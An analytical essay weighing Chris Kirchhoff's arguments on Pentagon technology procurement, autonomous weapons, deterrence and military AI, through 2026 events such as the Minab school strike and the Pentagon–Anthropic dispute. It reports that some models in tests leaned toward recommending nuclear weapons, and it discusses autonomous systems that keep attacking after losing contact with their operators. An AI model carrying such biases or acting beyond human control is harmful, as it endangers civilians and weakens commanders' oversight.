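The Abrams tanks are a weaker example than he suggests. Ukraine can't have withdrawn all 31 if it had already lost a quarter of them. In April 2024, American officials put the losses at five, or 16 per cent, though they may have reached a quarter by July, when he spoke. Ukraine later sent Abrams back into combat and accepted 49 more from Australia, so it evidently didn't consider them useless.

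Kirchhoff has a better case on cost. Russia attacked Kyiv's power supply with Iranian-made drones that cost about $20,000 each, and Ukraine shot at them with missiles that cost between $140,000 and $500,000 each. Even if every missile hit, Ukraine paid 7 to 25 times as much to stop each drone as Russia paid for it. Firing two missiles at each drone would double that ratio.

The cost ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A $500,000 missile is worth firing if it saves a power station, and a rich country can afford a bad ratio for longer than a poor one. But missiles take a long time to make, so the defender may run out of them before running out of money. The obvious remedy is a cheaper interceptor, which fits Kirchhoff's call for low-cost systems but is not an argument against tanks or carriers.

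### LaPlante's questions

Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, rejected this reading of Ukraine in November 2022. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine," he said, arguing that what mattered was "hardcore production of really serious weaponry". He advised anyone who heard an exciting story about a DIU project to ask when it would go into production, how many units would be made, what each would cost, and how it would work against China.

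Kirchhoff answered with examples from Ukraine. Microsoft helped fend off Russian cyberattacks, and Amazon carried 10 million gigabytes of government and banking data out of the country on portable drives. Ukrainian spotters in pickup trucks used Starlink to stream video for targeting. Even HIMARS, the American rocket launcher that he calls the war's most lethal ground weapon, received its directions through "something that can be bought on Amazon". He praised LaPlante for getting weapons and ammunition to Ukraine. He told ChinaTalk that new combat power would come from a "synthesis" of digital technology with artillery, tanks and trenches.

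That disproves LaPlante's remark about tech bros, but it doesn't answer his questions. It is also in tension with Kirchhoff's advice on what to cut. If Starlink matters because it makes rocket launchers more accurate, its value depends on having launchers and rockets, and an army that cut them to pay for terminals could end up weaker. His examples support adding commercial technology to old weapons more clearly than they support replacing them.

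### From Ukraine to the Pacific

LaPlante's question about China is the hardest one for Kirchhoff. Small drones at the Ukrainian front fly a few dozen miles at most, while Guam, the main American base in the region, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. At that distance, a workshop can't send over a modified drone the next morning. It could send new software, but only while communications work. Freymann and Halem (2026) say in *The Arsenal of Democracy* that planners must assume China would attack American military satellites.

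The two agree with much of Kirchhoff's diagnosis. They write that the US isn't generally losing its technological edge but is losing the ability to field it "at scale, at speed, and under constant pressure". They want much wider use of the flexible contracts that DIU built its method on, and drones and satellites cheap enough for commanders to lose by the thousand. They also want the Pentagon to buy into commercial satellite networks, so his Starlink example applies to the Pacific better than the small drones do.

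But their list of urgent purchases differs from his. They expect drones to add to existing weapons but probably not replace them, and they list munitions and submarines alongside drones as the most urgent industrial investments. By their estimate, the US has fewer than 3,000 of its main stealthy air-launched cruise missiles and about 400 of the anti-ship version, and could run out of missiles within weeks of heavy fighting. It has fewer than 50 attack submarines against a requirement of 66, and less than 60 per cent of them are operational at any time. Only two shipyards can build them, delivering 1.2 a year when the navy wants at least two, and faster contracts with start-ups won't train the nuclear welders needed to build more.

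Freymann and Halem also disagree with him about carriers. They concede that nobody knows how well carriers will survive in the 2030s, but consider them the best way to deliver a large volume of fire today. They compare drones to the torpedo, a small, cheap weapon that many strategists in the late nineteenth century thought would make the battleship obsolete. Instead, big navies built destroyers to protect their battleships from torpedo boats, and the combination lasted for fifty years. Carriers may survive drones in a similar way, although a carrier within range of hundreds of accurate missiles faces a different problem from a battleship hunted by small boats.

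They also question how close the US is to defeat. Kirchhoff cites unidentified war games that the US lost, but they write that the best public ones suggest the US would probably win a large war with China today, though with significant losses and by a shrinking margin.

### Whether fewer rules would help

Kirchhoff and other technology advocates blame the Pentagon's slowness partly on a 1993 dinner there, the "Last Supper", where officials told defence companies to expect mergers because the budget could no longer support them all. Kirchhoff calls the resulting consolidation "a disaster for the nation". Mullins (2026), who advised the deputy defence secretary from 2023 to 2025, disputes this history in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*. She argues that the industry was already shrinking in the 1980s, and that after the dinner the government tried much the same reforms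 that Silicon Valley recommends now. Laws of 1994 and 1996 cut military-specific rules and made commercial products the default choice. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce fell by half between 1989 and 1999, leaving fewer people to manage more complicated contracts.

She thinks the Pentagon lacks state capacity, that is, enough skilled officials to choose technology, negotiate prices and check what the contractor delivers. Between 2015 and 2020 that workforce grew by 18 per cent, while the contracts it handled grew by 41 per cent. She includes DIU among several initiatives that did not address this problem.

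The 1990s can't settle the argument, because the government cut rules and staff at the same time. Lighter rules might have worked with enough people to apply them. Kirchhoff is also less of a deregulator than the executives Mullins mainly criticizes. He wants the Pentagon to hire more technologists. The heroine of his own story, Lauren Dailey, was a civil servant who knew acquisition law better than her superiors did, which is a good example of state capacity.

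Mullins's point about prices does apply to DIU. Under flexible contracts, officials see less of a company's costs and have to rely on their general knowledge of the market. If the Pentagon goes straight from testing one drone to ordering thousands, as Kirchhoff would like, it will place the order knowing little about what the drone costs to make in bulk.

She also expects the new companies to behave like the old ones. Anduril has bought nine companies since its founding in 2017, and Palantir seven since 2013. Weinberger and Panter (2026), in *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, call such firms "neo-primes" and ask what happens when a military depends on technology it doesn't own. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) adds that military money is drawing technology companies from consumers towards government contracts. That should worry Kirchhoff,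 since in his account the consumer market made these companies fast.

### What has changed since 2023

Replicator's goal was to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by then. Freymann and Halem warn that without a clearer role in war plans, such efforts risk becoming "expensive science projects". Slow deliveries under the Pentagon's later drone initiative suggest that production, which LaPlante had told people to ask about, has remained a problem even with strong support from top leaders.

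AI software has moved much faster. In January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI strategy that comes close to adopting Kirchhoff's iPhone argument. Under it, the department must deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that pressure to move fast can reduce tolerance for thorough evaluation and debate. Thirty days is very little time to find out how a new model fails when it helps plan an operation.

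Thunderforge, the planning system that Scale is building, is meant to combine the two production systems. Kirchhoff told Axios that it builds the best commercial models into a "very bespoke" system for military commands. In principle, the Pentagon can then replace the model every few months and keep the rest. He said it would give commanders a decision-making advantage, but offered no figures on whether planning had become faster or the plans better.

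People from the technology industry now hold senior posts, as Kirchhoff recommended. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the army, according to Glickman in *The War Over Defense Tech*. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, is a former Silicon Valley executive. Their appointments haven't guaranteed good relations with suppliers. In February 2026 a Fortune headline described Michael as leading "the war against Anthropic", and CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) compared the friction to the rift after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Kirchhoff recalls that the earlier rift was so bad that Google wouldn't let Carter speak on its campus.

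New firms such as Palantir and Anduril are winning more money, with billions of dollars in contracts since January 2025, but their share of total spending matters more to Kirchhoff's argument. That share could stay small because the total may grow so much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's $1.5 Trillion Ask* reported in November 2026 that the administration had asked Congress for $1.5 trillion in defence spending, the largest request ever. Contracts worth $15 billion would be only 1 per cent of that. According to Kirchhoff's 2023 chapter, the last time Trump raised the budget sharply, spending grew by $98 billion, or 16 per cent, and most of the new money went to existing programmes.

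## Autonomous weapons, deterrence and control of military AI

Kirchhoff wants the Pentagon to buy faster partly because he thinks autonomous weapons are "here to stay". In July 2024, he told Conversations with Tyler that a country that decides not to pursue them is "going to lose". US policy is now consistent with this view. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite the military's drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

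Kirchhoff takes opponents of autonomous weapons seriously. While at the Pentagon, he donated part of his salary to Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign. He also sat in on White House meetings with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading supporter of a ban. He respected Russell as a technologist but thought he argued "without any sense of the literature on strategic stability", the research on conditions that give rival powers little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis.

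### The case against a ban

Kirchhoff objects to a ban mainly because nobody could verify it. Inspectors can check limits on nuclear weapons because a bomb requires specialised technology, and they can check limits on chemical and biological weapons "a little bit". He thinks software is too difficult to check. If a country obeys a ban but can't tell whether its rival does, it may be disarming unilaterally.

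The same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous, depending on its software. An inspector who examined that software couldn't know whether the owner would replace it later that day. Uranium enrichment plants and missile silos are much harder to change or hide.

Kirchhoff is less accurate about what a ban would have prohibited. He said that if Russell's side had succeeded in "pausing military development using AI", then "we would be even more imperiled in Ukraine today". But the open letter that Russell and thousands of other researchers signed in 2015 called only for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and it excluded remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons aimed at people and requires meaningful human control over the rest. Under either proposal, Ukraine could have kept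 its image-analysis software and most of the drones it was flying in 2024. It would have had to give up some drones that find their own targets after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, which would have been a real loss.

States have signed unverifiable bans before, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also has no inspectors, but states have mostly observed it, probably because such lasers were never very useful. Autonomous weapons are useful, so states would be strongly tempted to cheat. Kirchhoff's objection is therefore strong against a ban on possessing them, but weaker against rules on how armies may use them. Nobody can verify in advance that an army will obey the laws of war either, and those laws still restrain some armies.

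### The nuclear analogy

Kirchhoff also argues that rivals may be safer if they all have the technology. He said the consensus among scholars is that nuclear weapons have reduced conflict between great powers, and that this shows "technological parity can have a stabilizing effect". He thinks the question of killer robots is "very similar".

Tyler Cowen replied that this was "a frequency-versus-intensity issue". Nuclear weapons may make great wars rarer but far worse. If they made such a war five times less likely but twenty times deadlier, expected deaths would be four times higher, even though most generations would live in peace. Kirchhoff answered, "Oh, sure," and added that not everybody should have a nuclear weapon, but he didn't say why rarer wars would justify deadlier ones.

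"Consensus" also overstates the agreement among scholars. Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make states more careful, and Scott Sagan replied that the organisations in charge of the weapons have accidents. Others think a nuclear stalemate makes smaller wars safer to fight, because neither side expects the other to escalate to nuclear war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* applies it to military AI. India and Pakistan fought a war in Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 they attacked each other with drones and missiles.

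Even if nuclear weapons keep the peace, the reasons mostly don't apply to drones. A nuclear attack would bring ruinous retaliation, and the victim would usually know who attacked. Drones do less damage, and their owners can deny using them. When drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant in September 2019, the Houthis claimed responsibility, the US blamed Iran, and Iran denied it.

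Drones are also within reach of far more groups. The 2015 letter said that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so they "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. Kirchhoff's examples support Russell here. He told Cowen that drones are good for "anybody looking to defeat a conventional military", and his Middle Eastern cases are all armed groups attacking stronger powers.

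By the end of the interview, Kirchhoff himself had dropped the nuclear analogy. He called AI "not at all like nuclear", because a state either has a bomb or doesn't, while two countries' AI will differ more like an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12. He expects this to give countries time to adjust, without a sudden shift in power that might tempt one of them to start a war. This is a better argument for calm than the nuclear analogy, but it gives no reason to think that parity in AI would deter anyone.

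### Parity, superiority and a thin lead

Two weeks earlier, in the interview that Goldsmith and colleagues published, Kirchhoff had described success differently, saying the US should adopt technology fast enough to create "such overwhelming superiority" that it can deter conflict. But he expects the American lead to stay narrow, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody is likely to gain a "permanent and towering military advantage".

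These claims imply different kinds of deterrence. Nuclear parity deters by the threat of punishment, because each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Overwhelming superiority can also deter by denial, convincing China that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. A narrow lead makes both less certain, and the US would have to keep renewing it, since an opponent who expects the lead to disappear next year can wait until it does.

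The claims are most consistent if the US is trying to defend a place such as Taiwan and doesn't need to be stronger than China everywhere. To invade, China would have to carry an army across the Taiwan Strait and keep it supplied. Taiwan and its allies would only have to sink enough ships to stop the invasion, and they might manage that with weapons no better than China's. A small technological lead could then be enough for defense, as long as they had plenty of weapons.

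But this version requires drones to favour the defender, and Kirchhoff told Cowen that they are "primarily offensive dominant". If he means that drones are better at hitting things than at protecting them, the two claims are compatible, because a drone that hits a landing ship helps defend Taiwan. The almost frozen front in Ukraine also suggests that drones can help whoever is holding ground. But if he means that attacking first gives an advantage, parity is dangerous, because each side has a reason not to wait.

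A newer paper from Kirchhoff's employer, Scale AI, makes the tension worse. He and Michael Gibson led the working group for *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which is about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The paper proposes "deterrence by decision advantage", in which American forces would understand the battlefield and change their plans much faster than the enemy, like a chess player making three moves for each of the opponent's. It claims that the first nation to build such systems fully into its military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century", and that the window for the US to secure this advantage "is closing fast".

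That is hard to reconcile with his statement that AI would bring "shades of gray". If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to finish would dominate the century, they would have a reason to act before the US finished. Decision advantage is also hard to display. China can count aircraft carriers from space, but it can't see how good an American planning system is, and demonstrating the system would help China copy or counter it.

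When Kirchhoff spoke to Axios in December 2025, he was still asking when autonomous systems would add to deterrence. The case for buying them quickly is based on the assumption that they will.

### Accidental war and unreliable systems

The Council on Foreign Relations interviewer asked Kirchhoff whether the US might end up with a way of fighting that it couldn't control very well. He called this "very much an open question". He said the military has to plan in advance how its autonomous systems will behave when an enemy jams communications. He also warned that it is sometimes too easy to start a war by accident, and gave the Gulf of Tonkin as an example.

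In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. The crews had misread their radar and sonar. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and within days Congress authorised him to use force in Vietnam. People made that mistake without autonomous weapons, and they had hours to notice it. An autonomous ship with the same false contacts could open fire in seconds, and an autonomous ship on the other side could fire back.

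Autonomous weapons are also dangerous when they lose communications. Suppose a commander sends underwater drones to sink ships in a strait, and the two governments then agree to a ceasefire. If the drones can't receive messages, they will keep attacking until their instructions or batteries run out. China would try to cut American communications in a war over Taiwan, so planners can't treat this as a rare exception.

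Scale AI recommends moving commanders from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. It expects that some systems may need "full autonomy for extended periods" where jamming is heavy. It also insists on testing so that commanders do not hand authority to a "black box".

Kirchhoff told Axios that he doesn't "worry about the killer robots quite yet", because building AI systems that work reliably is very difficult. This is reassuring only if armies wait for reliable systems before using them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a counterexample in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but they didn't fully understand what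 the automation was doing. After the second accident, the military in effect took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion, so the army also lost most of the weapon's benefit.

AI advice could also cause escalation without any autonomous weapon. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes tests in which the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to recommend that states pursue nuclear weapons. Officers don't have to follow such advice, and a model's test answers may not predict what it would recommend in a real crisis. But such a bias could easily go unnoticed in a planning tool that produces hundreds of options.

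### What Chinese experts fear

Many Chinese specialists share these worries. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most by people linked to the PLA or the arms industry. Almost all that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale use of AI to make crises more uncertain. Others feared that states would rush systems into service before testing them properly, or that errors in nuclear command systems could start a nuclear war.

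Existing Chinese military theory is more confident, holding that China can control escalation in a conventional crisis and even gain from it. If China's leaders came to share the experts' fears, American autonomous weapons might deter them because nobody could be sure what would happen next. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of deterrence "the threat that leaves something to chance". This deterrence is much riskier than the superiority Kirchhoff wants, because it works only if a catastrophe is possible. Bresnick found no sign that Beijing was about to change its approach, and the articles are not official guidance.

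In CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (April 2026), Scharre accepts much of Kirchhoff's case. He wants the military to adopt AI faster, and thinks American laboratories' lead of a few months makes no difference when armies need years to absorb a technology. But he also wants the Pentagon to speed up its safety checks at the same rate, with new standards, evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

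The Pentagon has been reducing its capacity for such testing. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Kirchhoff's recommendations about speed have had far more influence than the claim in his company's paper that testing is essential.

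### The Minab school strike

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how fast AI-assisted targeting has become. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, confirmed that his command uses AI but said humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

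An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Whether AI contributed is still disputed. In March the radio programme Science Friday discussed speculation that Anthropic's model Claude had misidentified a civilian target, but noted that American officials considered it unlikely that AI was to blame. By November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* was describing press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

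If the explanation in the press is right, both software and people failed. An old database can list a school as a military building whether or not AI uses it, and an officer with more time might have checked. Kirchhoff wants AI to help commanders decide faster, but speed doesn't help them when the information is wrong. Requiring human approval for each strike would not have prevented this one either, if Cooper's account applies to it.

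### What Trump and Xi said about human control

In November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more specifically that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

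A promise that humans will be "involved" might require only that someone set a drone's instructions before launch, even if the drone chooses its target six hours later. Or it might mean that a person must approve each attack, which would rule out the long periods of full autonomy that Scale expects under jamming. Neither government has said which it means, and the verification problem that Kirchhoff described applies to both.

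The two countries could still reduce the danger without verifying each other's software. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, proposes expert talks on conventional as well as nuclear weapons, to help each side tell an accident from an intended attack. Stokes and Remler ask, for example, what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel will help only if each side answers the other, and in 2023 China ignored the American defence secretary's calls about its spy balloon.

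Talks of this kind suit Kirchhoff's position better than a ban, because they wouldn't require the US to give up any weapons and they address the risk of accidental war, which he says he fears.

### Who should build military AI

In 2024 some people in the AI industry were arguing that the government should take over the leading laboratories, as it had run the Manhattan Project. Kirchhoff thinks this would be a mistake. He told Conversations with Tyler that the government's national laboratories do some things very well but are also "a place where good science goes to die". DIU had to persuade AI engineers to take a 50 per cent pay cut to work for the Pentagon. He would rather have private companies build AI while the FBI and intelligence agencies help protect those companies from foreign states. He cites a precedent from cybersecurity, where the government gave company executives security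 clearances so that it could warn them about attacks.

His model for the arrangement is commercial spaceflight, an idea he credits to Michael Page, a former colleague at Anthropic. Kirchhoff's first job after college was on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which convinced him that no private company could safely launch people. The shuttle had 5,100 critical failure points, he told ChinaTalk. SpaceX has since launched people safely, at far lower cost. He now asks whether the government could "bolt onto itself private AI companies" the way NASA buys launches, with "minimal engineering oversight" of how the company operates its spacecraft.

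The comparison is a good argument that private companies can handle dangerous technology. But an AI model is harder to test than a space capsule, which NASA can first fly without a crew, because the model has thousands of uses and its maker may replace it within months. Spaceflight also shows the risk of a government depending on a company that disagrees with it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, he threatened to retire the capsule that was NASA's only American means of getting astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours.

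The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind in 2026. Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets by themselves, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). It also wanted a promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the model without these restrictions. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step it had never taken against an American company, but by April a court order had blocked the designation. A Pentagon memo also required the department to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology, according to War on the Rocks. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic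 by October* (2026).

Scharre thinks elected governments should set the rules for military AI, but he agrees with the companies that language models aren't reliable enough to make life-and-death decisions alone. He accepts that a company can refuse to sell and that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, but he objects to the government punishing a company for its terms.

The dispute partly supports Kirchhoff. Several companies make capable models, so the Pentagon could replace one supplier without nationalising it. Scale AI advises the military to combine models from many sources for much the same reason, though this advice also suits its business of building systems around other companies' models. But replacing Claude took the Pentagon months, during which its staff had to move existing work when they could have been adopting something new.

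Kirchhoff's model doesn't settle who decides what the military may do with a company's AI. A company and the military can easily cooperate on security when both want to keep out Chinese spies, but cooperation is much harder when the company objects to the military's plans. In this case the company objected to autonomous weapons, which Kirchhoff considers inevitable. If the Pentagon deals only with companies that set no limits on how their AI is used, it loses a warning from the people who know best where their models fail.

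A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting on the commercial frontier models the military uses and have the defence secretary write voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).
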